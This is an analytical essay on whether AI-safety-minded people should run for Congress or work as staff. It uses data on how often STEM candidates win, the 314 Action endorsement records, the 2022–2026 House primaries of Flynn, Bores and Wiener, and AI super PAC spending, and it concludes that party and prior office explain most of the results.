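Supporters of the staff route worry first that most campaigns lose. Running takes months or years of full-time work, often without a salary, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a smaller race can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A losing candidate keeps the contacts and experience but could have spent that time in a policy job.

They also fear that a candidate will tie the issue to one party. 80,000 Hours lists this as one way to do harm in AI policy, because opponents can more easily dismiss AI safety once it is associated with one ideological camp. A candidate normally has to choose a party, then defend its positions on taxes and abortion as well as on AI. Scientists who do this may lose the trust that lets them brief both sides. Kosar noticed a change in his audience after merely moving to a conservative think tank.

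Staff jobs carry some of the same risk. Nearly all jobs in congressional offices are partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can keep someone from getting a job in the other party's offices. But few voters know an aide's name, so they are less likely to associate the issue with the aide's party. People who want to fully protect their neutrality would have to work for an agency such as the Congressional Research Service, where they can explain the options but can't push for one.

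People who favor pressuring sitting politicians worry mainly that a candidacy ties up money and attention in one seat. They fear that a defeat can scare other politicians off the issue, and that a winner may drop it to stay in office.

### What the disagreement turns on

The case for staff posts and expert advice holds only if legislators hire technical people and listen to them before taking a public position. The details that staff control must also matter more than the decisions they don't control, such as whether a bill gets a vote. And the expert has to do something that another person hired for the same job would not have done.

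The case for pressuring sitting politicians depends on them changing their behavior when voters or donors change what they reward. Public concern also has to last beyond one election and stay on the right subject, since anger about data centers may do nothing for AI safety. The groups applying the pressure must know what to ask for, and their opponents must not be able to cancel its effect by outspending them.

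Evidence can help with several of the points in dispute:

1. How often do technically trained candidates win when the count includes everyone who ran, and does their training attract votes?
2. Did money for and against AI regulation change the results of congressional races, or did party decide them?
3. Do parties and independents who win seats on a single issue go on to change the law?
4. How much can a new member do for a technology bill without a committee chair's support?
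5. Do legislators with technical training vote differently from colleagues in the same party, or write better technology law?
6. Do technical staff and neutral advice change what legislators do, or only what they know?
7. Does a small chance of a seat offer one person more influence than a staff or advisory job that they are likelier to get?

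## How often technically trained candidates win, and why

Reporters profiled many of the scientists and engineers who ran for Congress in 2018, but the candidates who attract reporters are not a fair sample. *Science* magazine listed 48 candidates, including health professionals (Marshall, 2018, *Most science candidates lost, but is that a win for Trump?*). Motta found 194 candidates with STEM backgrounds and recorded how far each got.

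Of the 194 candidates, about 120 (62%) lost their primary and about 56 (29%) got past it. The other 9% did neither, probably because most of them withdrew. Of those who got past the primary, about 33 lost the general election and about 23 won a seat, or 12% of the 194.

### A newcomer's chances

Those 23 winners include people who were already in Congress, such as the physicist Bill Foster, and sitting members usually win. Anyone deciding whether to run needs the rate for newcomers. Scientific American's *Scientist–Politicians Rack Up Wins on Election Day* counted nine people with technical backgrounds who were entering the House, seven of them Democrats and two Republicans. It also counted Jacky Rosen, a former computer programmer, but she was moving from the House to the Senate. If Motta's 23 winners include all nine newcomers, the other 14 were mostly sitting members, and the newcomers'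 rate is easy to estimate:

194 − 14 = 180 candidates

9 ÷ 180 = 0.05, or 5%

The win rate is almost the same for first-time candidates alone. They made up three quarters of Motta's group, or about 146 people, and nine winners out of 146 is 6%. This estimate combines two counts that may define STEM differently, and some outlets listed more winners, but even 15 winners would raise the rate only to about 10%.

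Newcomers in general face similar odds. *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (Bonica, 2016) records the education and careers of all 5,005 people who ran for Congress in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Roughly 70 to 110 newcomers entered Congress after each election, about 7% of the candidates who were not already members. The comparison is loose because the years differ, but it doesn't suggest that technical training made a newcomer much more or less likely to win.

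Research scientists seem to have done worse than the group as a whole. Marshall reported that only two first-time candidates with science doctorates won their primaries in 2018, and both lost in November. Randy Wadkins, a University of Mississippi biochemist featured in Zimmer's *Meet the Scientists Still in the Running for Congressional Seats*, won the Democratic nomination in the north of the state but lost to the Republican incumbent by about two to one.

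Motta also found that candidates backed by 314 Action's political action committee tended to do better than those without its support. The group's money and training may have helped them, or the group may have chosen people who were already likely to win. A descriptive study of one election can't separate the two explanations. Because 2018 was a very good year for Democrats, a STEM candidate running in an average year would probably have somewhat worse odds than Motta's figures imply.

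### Where a success rate of 82% comes from

314 Action's own results look far better than 5%, though much of the difference depends on which candidates are counted. In 2018, it endorsed 22 candidates for federal office, and eight (36%) won. In 2026, its campaign arm backed 17 House candidates, and 14 (82%) won.

| Who counts | Candidates | Winners | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All STEM candidates for Congress, 2018 | 194 | about 23 | 12% |
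| The same, without winners already in Congress | about 180 | about 9 | 5% |
| 314 Action's federal endorsees, 2018 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Those endorsees who reached the general election | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 314 Action's state and local endorsees, 2018 | more than 50 | more than 30 | about 60% |
| 314 Action Fund's House candidates, 2026 | 17 | 14 | 82% |

A selection effect is a misleading success rate that results from counting people who were chosen for their good chances. The third and fourth rows describe the same organization in the same year, but the fourth leaves out the nine endorsees who lost their primaries. Scientific American counted ten wins and five losses in 2018. Its count included two winning Republicans, whom 314 Action had not endorsed, but no losing Republicans and no one who had lost a primary.

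The 2024 figures have a similar problem, because they give no number of losers from which to calculate a success rate. 314 Action called that year its most successful to date and reported helping to elect or re-elect 248 Democratic scientists, 225 of them in state and local races. The group helped seven newcomers into the House. While votes were still being counted that November, 314 Action (2024) listed four of its challengers' races as too close to call, and only one of the four, in California, ended up among the seven wins. At least three challengers therefore lost, which puts the success rate for new House candidates at roughly 70% at most.

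In 2026, too, a count that starts in the autumn leaves out candidates who lost in the spring and summer primaries. The fund was working with 49 candidates for federal or statewide office in October 2025, before any of the primaries (314 Action, 2025). Some of them were running for senator or governor, so the drop from 49 to 17 House candidates doesn't measure how many lost. The fund spent more on the primaries than on the general election, $14.5 million against $7.6 million, according to *Six STEM Candidates on Frontlines of Taking Back The House* (Giagnorio, 2026).

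The same memo described the fund's endorsees as "well-positioned to win in November". A group with limited money has good reason to choose such people. The fund's success rate therefore reflects both how well it picks candidates and how much it helps them.

314 Action Fund could choose from a wider field in 2026. *314 Action Fund Surpasses 500 Downballot Endorsements* (Giagnorio, 2026) reports that the fund endorsed more than 500 candidates for state and local office, about ten times as many as in 2018. The results for all of these candidates would be a better test than 17 House races, though they would still leave out applicants the fund turned down.

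### Seats, waves and earlier careers

The choice of seat explains part of the fund's record. Four of its seven new House members in 2024 ran for open seats that Democrats already held, where the primary was the harder contest. In 2026 the fund named six of its 17 House races as toss-ups. Only three of its House candidates lost, so at least three of the six in toss-ups won, as did at least eight of the other 11. Most of those 11 were therefore probably running where a Democrat had the advantage.

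The national mood explains another part. Democrats had flipped 43 House seats by the time Knurick wrote, with some races still uncalled. The fund backed 14 winning House candidates, so even if all of them flipped seats, at least 29 other Democrats did so without its backing.

A candidate's training stays the same between elections, so it can't explain why the same person wins one race and loses another. Amish Shah, the emergency physician, lost Arizona's 1st district in 2024 and won it in 2026. Elaine Luria, a Navy-trained nuclear engineer, won a Virginia seat in the Democratic wave of 2018 and lost it in 2022, a better year for Republicans. The parties' changing fortunes fit both results, although Shah was also better known the second time and Luria had a voting record to defend.

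Some losing candidates came close in Republican districts and credited their scientific approach. Joseph Kopser, a technology entrepreneur with an engineering degree, lost a conservative Texas district by about three points in 2018, the narrowest margin there in decades. He told supporters that facts and science had brought the race "so much closer together". On the same day, Beto O'Rourke, who studied English literature, came within three points of winning Texas's U.S. Senate seat.

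Democrats of many backgrounds were gaining ground in Republican districts in early 2018. Hiral Tipirneni, a physician, lost an Arizona special election by six points in April 2018, in a district that Trump had carried by 21, according to Scientific American's *For Scientists Running for Congress, Victory Doesn't Depend on Science* (2018). A month earlier, Conor Lamb, a former prosecutor, had won a Pennsylvania seat that Trump had carried by about 20.

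Local experts gave equally ordinary reasons for several of the 2018 victories. The political scientist Kent Redfield told Scientific American that the engineer Sean Casten and the nurse Lauren Underwood, both in Illinois, benefited from millions of dollars in outside money and from voters' anger at Trump and an unpopular Republican governor. Chrissy Houlahan, an industrial engineer, won a Pennsylvania district that new boundaries had made heavily Democratic, and the political analyst Terry Madonna told Marshall that the new map was "the" factor.

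Experience in office may be the most useful difference between the fund's recent winners and the 2018 newcomers. Six of the seven new House members it helped elect in 2024 had been state legislators. The seventh, George Whitesides, was a former NASA chief of staff and space company executive. Shah and Manny Rutinel, who flipped a Colorado seat in 2026, had also been state legislators. Such candidates have already won elections, know local donors and have colleagues who can endorse them, advantages that a scientist who leaves a laboratory to run for Congress lacks.

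### Who the winners of 2026 were

The 2026 winners also had different jobs from the people 314 Action's founder first hoped to recruit. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews became the first pediatrician to win a U.S. Senate seat. Abdul El-Sayed, a physician and epidemiologist, won Michigan's Senate race, and Amy Acton, a doctor who had run Ohio's health department, won that state's governorship. The four people Knurick named as flipping House seats were a physician, two nurses and a microbiologist.

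The label fits even some of the others only loosely. Giagnorio introduced Rutinel, whom Knurick calls a microbiologist, as a "former state representative and first responder". Christina Bohannan, the fund's candidate in one Iowa toss-up, trained as an engineer but became a law professor. Rebecca Bennett, in New Jersey, was a Navy test pilot and then worked in healthcare. Knurick's list of encouraging results for science also includes Xavier Becerra, the new governor of California, a lawyer and former health secretary.

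This group's success rate is therefore weak evidence of a software engineer's prospects. Health workers have an advantage because voters care about their subject. In 2018 exit polls, health care and the economy ranked highest among voters' concerns, while a Pew survey that fall put the environment tenth. The Washington Examiner's *Democrat doctors run anti-MAHA campaigns for midterm elections* (2026) found that nearly all of Andrews's campaign messages drew on her 20 years as a pediatrician. A machine-learning researcher's career would be harder to connect to South Carolina voters' concerns.

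### The missing comparison

To learn whether technical training helps, a researcher would compare STEM candidates with other candidates of the same party who ran in similar districts, in the same year, with similar money and experience. No such comparison seems to have been published for 2026. A crude version is possible for the 2018 primaries, because Naughton, 314 Action's founder, told Marshall that more than 140 Democrats had started out in the races her group was involved in.

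If she meant the group's 22 federal endorsements, and each was in a different race, then the endorsees won 13 of the 22 nominations, or 59%. That left nine for the other 118 or more Democrats, so fewer than 8% of them can have won. The gap is so large partly because many of the 118 probably had little money and no political experience, while the endorsees included a sitting member of Congress and several state legislators. It would be fairer to compare each endorsee with the strongest rival in the race, and by that standard the endorsees won somewhat more than half the time.

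Aruna Miller's defeat shows that even a strong endorsee could lose. Miller, a civil engineer and Maryland state legislator, had raised more from outside donors than any of her seven opponents, and more than two dozen of her fellow legislators had endorsed her. She raised roughly $1.3 million in all, but David Trone, a businessman, spent over $10 million of his own money and beat her by ten points. In Southern California, 314 Action spent about $600,000 supporting a stem cell researcher and a former technology adviser to President Obama, and both lost their primaries. Alex Bores, who has a computer science degree, also lost a Manhattan primary in 2026.

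### Why lawyers win more often

Lawyers illustrate how large an occupational advantage can be in American elections. They make up 0.4% of American adults, but Bonica found that a lawyer was 54 times as likely as the average citizen to run for Congress and 99 times as likely to be a member. Lawyers were therefore about 22% of candidates (0.4% × 54) and 40% of members (0.4% × 99), so they won about twice as often as other candidates.

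Doctors were 11 times as likely as the average citizen to run and 12 times as likely to serve, so they run unusually often but have about average chances once they do. Lawyers and doctors were the only groups with a larger share of seats than of candidates, so people whose highest degree was a PhD did no better than average and may have done worse. Bonica's PhD group includes historians and economists as well as physicists. His figures also include incumbents, so part of the lawyers' lead may come from seats they won years earlier.

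Lawyers' advantage seems to come from raising money, and it appears as soon as the campaign begins. Among non-incumbent House candidates, lawyers raised an average of $96,098 from individuals in their first 90 days, while the others raised $44,012. Graduates of elite law schools averaged $145,726, and candidates without a four-year degree averaged $27,862. Voters' opinion of lawyers doesn't seem to explain the advantage. Bonica points to a Pew survey in which only 18% of Americans said that lawyers contribute a lot to society, against more than 65% for scientists, teachers and doctors.

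Lawyers might have more political experience, and donors might be responding to that. Bonica checked by excluding everyone who had held elected office, and the gap stayed about the same. He also measured early money over 30 and 180 days instead of 90 and got similar results. Testing different periods matters because researchers have no agreed definition of early money, as *Conceptualizing and Measuring Early Campaign Fundraising in Congressional Elections* (2025) points out.

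New candidates raise money largely from people they already know, starting with family, friends and colleagues. Bonica found that donors in a candidate's own profession provided an unusually large share of the early money. About seven in ten Harvard and Yale Law School alumni have made political donations large enough to appear in federal records. Lawyers at the hundred largest firms gave nearly $600 million over several elections.

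Strong early fundraising then attracts other support. When Rahm Emanuel ran the House Democrats' campaign committee in 2006, he and his staff judged candidates almost entirely by how much they had raised. The committee gave advertising and advice to those who had raised enough and shut out the rest.

All this matters most in primaries, where the candidates share a party label. The candidate who raised the most money won 79% of the contested primaries in Bonica's data. A model based on previous office, education and occupation, controlling for ideology and district, predicted the winner in only 58%. Some of that difference must arise because donors like to give to candidates they expect to win. Bonica's evidence on the first 90 days is more convincing than the 79% figure, since donors know less about who will win that early.

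Eric Ding, a Harvard epidemiologist who came third in a Pennsylvania primary in 2018, told Marshall that his fundraising started slowly and that he was lucky to know potential donors outside academia. Scientists also risk more by running. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed out that a lawyer who leaves Congress can practice law again, while a researcher who has been away for a few years may not be able to return to the field.

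314 Action tries to supply the missing donors. The group says its 49 candidates for federal and statewide office raised more than $10 million between July and September 2025. Andrews and Bohannan together raised at least $2.5 million of that, which leaves an average of about $160,000 for each of the other 47. The group also collected $6.6 million from its own donors for the 2026 campaigns and passed it on to the candidates. This money should help most in the early months, when the lawyers got ahead, and less if it arrives only after the primary.

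Bonica's remedy is a kind of scholarship. People with political promise but no rich friends would apply for a grant to live on while they campaigned. They would still have to raise money, but they could do it full time. He acknowledges it is unclear how such a grant would fit election law.

### Whether voters reward expertise

314 Action cites polls and election results as evidence that doctors and scientists have a "unique advantage" as trusted leaders. Polls on trust do favor them. In a 2024 Pew survey, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But someone can trust scientists in general and still prefer a different candidate.

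Political scientists use candidate-choice experiments to test how a candidate's occupation affects voters' choices. Each participant sees two invented candidates side by side, with short descriptions of their age, occupation, experience, and sometimes party. A computer assigns these traits at random, so the engineers and lawyers are on average alike in everything else. The effect of an occupation is the difference it makes to how often people choose a candidate. For example, if participants chose engineers 53% of the time and lawyers 48% of the time, the effect of being an engineer rather than a lawyer would be five percentage points.

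Most of these experiments were not designed to study scientists, but their results on other occupations are informative. Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer found in 2016 that people choosing between invented congressional candidates penalized those with a background in law, as Bonica notes. *Do Voters Dislike Working-Class Candidates?* (2016), by Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu, reports experiments in Britain, the United States and Argentina. Participants were as willing to vote for candidates from blue-collar jobs as for those from white-collar jobs, though few politicians in any of the three countries have done manual work.

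Voters in these experiments dislike lawyers and have nothing against manual workers, yet real legislatures contain many lawyers and hardly any manual workers. Voters' preferences about occupation evidently have little influence on who reaches office, so an experiment in which voters favored scientists would not show that scientists could win real seats.

Voters also give less weight to a candidate's occupation when they know the candidate's party. In Patricia Kirkland and Alexander Coppock's *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels* (2018), participants who weren't shown the candidates' parties gave more weight to experience than those who were. Without party labels, Republicans paid more attention to a candidate's career, and Democrats to time in political office. A technical career should therefore matter more in a primary or a nonpartisan city election than in a general election for Congress.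 If the result holds in real Democratic primaries, state legislators would have an advantage there over scientists who have never held office.

California ballots also provide some evidence. Candidates there can describe their occupation in up to three words next to their name, and campaigns sometimes go to court over the wording. In *Candidate Occupations and Voter Information Shortcuts* (2005), Monika McDermott found that voters used these descriptions to judge who was qualified for the office. The descriptions are likely to matter most in races that voters know little about, such as those for minor statewide posts, and less in expensive congressional races, where voters have usually heard much more about the candidates by the end.

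Expertise may help politicians more in changing voters' minds about a policy than in winning their votes. *Why Parties Can Benefit From Promoting Occupational Diversity in Legislatures* reports experiments in three Western democracies on whether politicians are more persuasive about a field they have worked in. Legislators who had worked in education were more persuasive on education in Germany, and those with healthcare experience were more persuasive on healthcare in the United States. Better arguments did not make up for a lack of experience. The advantage applied to the politician's own field, so it should help a doctor much more in an election about hospitals than in one about immigration.

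Experiments with invented candidates also leave out most of what decides a real race. These candidates don't have to give up a job or raise $100,000 from friends to enter. Participants read each candidate's occupation on the screen, while many real voters never learn what a candidate used to do unless the campaign pays to tell them. No opponent runs advertisements calling the scientist an out-of-touch academic. An experiment can measure how people respond to the word "engineer" when everything else is equal, but in a primary like Miller's, one candidate may have eight times as much money as another.

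In a Democratic primary, a scientist may not stand out on science. Scientific American reported that supporting action on climate change didn't push any candidate ahead in the 2018 primaries, because all the Democrats supported it. Nathan Gonzales, who edits the election forecasting newsletter Inside Elections, suggested that candidates use their background to raise money from other scientists and then "win on other points of distinction". He thought science might matter more in the general election, against Republicans who had embraced Trump's policies, and that political inexperience could appeal to voters tired of Washington.

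## AI regulation in American congressional races, 2022 to 2026

Carrick Flynn, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener all ran for the House with help from donors who worry about catastrophic risks, and only Wiener won. Each is a Democrat who won or lost against another Democrat, so party loyalty can't explain the results. Their races are therefore a better test of how much candidates and money matter than most contests in November 2026, when Democrats of every kind were winning.

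### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

Oregon gained a sixth House seat after the 2020 census, and nine Democrats entered the May 2022 primary for it. Flynn, a lawyer by training, had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness at research institutes in Oxford and Washington. He grew up in rural Oregon but had spent most of his career elsewhere, and he had never held office. He ran mainly on preventing the next pandemic.

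Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats beat Republicans, added about $1 million, and several of Flynn's rivals publicly objected to its taking sides in a primary. Andrea Salinas, a state representative and former congressional aide, received over $1 million in support from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's political committee, about a tenth of what Flynn's backers spent.

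Salinas won with about 37% of the vote to Flynn's 18%. He received some 13,000 votes, so Protect Our Future paid roughly $800 for each of them. The money probably did lift a newcomer into second place, but it also gave reporters and rivals a subject, and much of the coverage was about why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared who represented Salem. (A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.)

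### Alex Bores in Manhattan, 2026

Bores had advantages that Flynn lacked. He was a sitting state assemblyman and had already passed a law, the RAISE Act, on his main issue. The seat was open because Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan, is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country.

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, was also an assemblyman and had once worked for Nadler. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long history in Democratic politics, while Bores made AI regulation a key part of his campaign. Lasher had been the favorite, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). He won 39% of the vote and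 Bores about four points less, with Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, a distant third.

Bores's career in technology was also a liability. He had worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company, and says he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. His rivals also used his supporters against him. Newsday (2026) quoted Schlossberg telling Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

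Lasher, the winner, also supports AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either side, and he pledged to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. Brad Carson, a former congressman, runs Public First, the network that spent the most to elect Bores. Before the vote, he told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way."

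If Carson was right, the donors who backed Bores were paying for a difference in effort and expertise, since the two men would probably have cast the same votes on AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First also wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### What the race cost

Published totals for AI groups' spending on Bores range from $18 million to $27 million, mostly because outlets counted different groups at different times.

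| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsday, before the vote | over $10 million | $7.6 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, and Leading the Future |
| NOTUS, after the vote | about $13 million | about $8 million | Public First's network, and Leading the Future |
| Rogelberg, after the vote | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs favoring AI safety, and Leading the Future |

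Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a combined $21.3 million for the two main networks, the same as NOTUS. The remaining roughly $6 million in Rogelberg's figure came from allied groups. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million through one of them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, attributes about $15 million to Public First alone, which may include some of the allied money.

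These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher, because it was not an AI group. With that money included, outside groups spent about $19 million to elect Bores and about $18 million to defeat him or elect Lasher. Describing Bores as the victim of $8 million in industry money, or as the beneficiary of a two-to-one advantage, leaves out a large part of the spending.

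Anthropic and OpenAI were linked to the race's funding partly through individual donors. Leading the Future's money came largely from investors and OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, by Gage's count, but Sledge reports that the company barred spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers gave personally to the network's super PACs. Carson said his side had raised $30 million from other sources before Anthropic's first gift.

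### Scott Wiener in San Francisco, 2026

Wiener ran for the seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He is a lawyer who was elected to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2010 and to the state Senate in 2016. His Senate district covers the whole city, so nearly every voter in the congressional district had already seen his name on a ballot. He was at least as well known for his housing laws as for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

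California sends the top two candidates in its primary to the general election, whatever their party. In November, Wiener faced Connie Chan, a Democratic member of the Board of Supervisors. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Chan conceded the day after the election, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer who had entered the race before Pelosi announced her retirement, did not make the November ballot.

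Public First supported Wiener, but his race never became a fight between AI groups. Three weeks after the California primary, Kovacevich called Manhattan the only contest so far in which both sides had spent heavily against each other. Leading the Future had good reason not to attack Wiener. He was a strong favorite with his own base of support, and its attacks on Bores had already prompted the other side to spend more than twice as much in response.

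### Why Wiener won and the others lost

Among the three candidates, more financial backing did not lead to better results. Flynn had the largest financial advantage and did worst, while Bores, in a race with roughly even outside spending, came within a few thousand votes of winning.

Experience in office fits the results better. Flynn had none, Bores had represented part of Manhattan for three and a half years, and Wiener had represented San Francisco for almost sixteen. Flynn and Bores both lost to state legislators. An endorsement from the retiring member seems to matter less, because Nadler's choice won and Pelosi's lost.

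In these races, the more a campaign depended on one issue, the worse it did. Flynn was known for little except pandemics and his donor, Bores for AI and a few other causes, and Wiener for a long list of laws. But Wiener also had the most experience, and three races are too few to tell whether that or his broader record helped him win.

Technical training doesn't line up with the results at all. Bores was the only one of the three who had it.

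### What outside money can do in a primary

Donors prefer likely winners, so the effect of campaign spending is hard to isolate. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, because their personal qualities stayed about the same while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

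Levitt studied general elections, in which most people vote for their party, but primaries give campaigns more room to persuade. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or in person. On average, the contacts had about zero effect on people's choice in general elections, but they did change some votes in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters decide.

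The effect of advertising also fades quickly. The campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomize where and when it bought television time. Perry's support rose by several points where the advertising was heaviest, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

These findings suggest that outside money should help most when it supports an unknown candidate in a primary and arrives shortly before people vote. They don't show the effect of a super PAC spending $10 million on one House seat, which is far more than most of the studies cover. Flynn's defeat suggests that the later millions help much less than the first.

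The Manhattan race allows a rough check on Neyman's guess that $300 of advertising would gain Bores one vote. At that price, $19 million would have gained about 63,000 votes. A four-point margin of a few thousand votes implies that roughly 100,000 people voted, and Bores would have received about 35,000 votes. So each $300 can't have gained him a vote at that scale unless the $18 million spent on the other side cancelled most of the effect, in which case donors on each side were mainly paying to offset the other side's spending.

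Other primaries in 2026 gave mixed results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency super PACs, which pioneered the strategy that Leading the Future copied, spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs. About $30.8 million of that, or 64%, backed the winning side. This is better than chance, but the groups could choose candidates who were already ahead. Their largest failure was in Illinois, where they spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic Senate nomination.

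The strongest case that AI groups changed the result of a primary comes from North Carolina. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on primary night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In a race that close, the spending could have decided the result even if its effect was small, but so could almost anything else either campaign did.

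### The AI groups' record in November

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count. Groups that want light regulation, mainly Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Stan's total, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers probably include different groups.

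Most of the money went to primaries. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, according to Sledge, and 42% of that went to the Bores race. Shortly before the general election, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and still had $34 million in the bank. Stan puts its final general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

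A political group can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates in safe seats, even if it has little influence on the results. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, or 92%. White grouped the races by how close they had looked beforehand and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. 314 Action's figures have the same weakness, as does any list of Leading the Future's winners. Leading the Future's spending in a safe seat doesn't change who wins, though it may still get the attention of a grateful member.

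Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, the pediatrician whom 314 Action supported. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. White's figure of nearly $4.1 million, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), covers both Graham's primary runoff and the general election. The network's other two losses were in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race the network entered, perhaps because its North Carolina money went to an earlier primary and it spent comparatively little in Montana.

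Candidates Public First backed won 10 of 17 congressional races, according to Bloomberg. Two smaller groups on the same side concentrated on attacking politicians they considered too close to the industry. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance five in the general election, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican who lost Ohio's Senate race, so the often-quoted record of 11 for 11 covers ten people, nine of them Republicans.

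Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors the AI industry, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, all of whom lost.

### How much the landslide explains

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that, the morning after the election, the Associated Press had at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats moving from Republicans to Democrats. The House figure later passed 40. Democrats also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. In a year like that, groups that back Democrats will look more effective than groups that back Republicans, whatever their positions on AI.

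Both networks supported candidates from both parties, so it is possible to compare the effect of party with that of the networks' positions. The table includes the general-election candidates Gage names, except those in safe seats. It also excludes Wiener because his opponent was a Democrat.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First (wants stronger rules) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
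| Leading the Future (wants lighter rules) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Of the 12 candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, who held his Senate seat in Nebraska against an independent. Party alone therefore predicted 11 of the 12 results. Predicting that the candidates backed by Public First would win and those backed by Leading the Future would lose would have been right for only seven, barely better than tossing a coin.

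Florida's 25th district is the most useful single case because the networks backed opposing candidates and reversed their usual party pairing. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer.

The same pattern appears among the Republican House seats that Democrats gained. Gage's lists show that groups favoring regulation spent money for the Democrat or against the Republican in nine of those races. Democrats gained more than thirty other Republican seats where her lists show no such spending.

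The comparison covers only twelve candidates, and the groups didn't choose them at random, so it can't rule out that AI money shifted the result by a point or two in some races. In Colorado's 8th district, for instance, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, after Larsen's group had spent $977,000 helping Manny Rutinel win the Democratic primary. The money may have mattered more in the primary, where Rutinel could not rely on his party's advantage.

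The landslide also can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. His loss is the group's best result, although a single incumbent can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whether industry money backfired

In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* took the November results as a rejection of technology companies' spending. According to Stan, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But failing to elect someone doesn't show that the money backfired, which would mean it left the candidate it opposed better off than if nobody had spent it.

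Much of the evidence for a general backlash concerns cryptocurrency. White counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. The groups had put $74.7 million behind the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. The AI groups' losses were much smaller and mostly involved Republicans.

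The argument that Leading the Future's spending backfired is strongest in the Bores race. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that advocates AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning a seat. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

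Polls alone don't establish this, because a serious candidate in an open race often starts in single digits and rises as voters start paying attention. The effect on donors is easier to trace. Larsen said he got involved in the race because of OpenAI's threats against candidates who wanted regulation, Newsday reported. Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future. So about $8 million in attack spending helped bring in $19 million for Bores, its target. Without the threat, he would have had far less financial support.

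Bores still lost, and Leading the Future may have cared more about what other politicians would conclude from the Manhattan race than about the race itself. Early signs don't suggest that his defeat frightened many of them. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won his state Senate contest after criticizing AI super PACs throughout his campaign. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November. But these are impressions from the weeks around an election, and Leading the Future still has money for 2028.

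### Whether supporting regulation won votes

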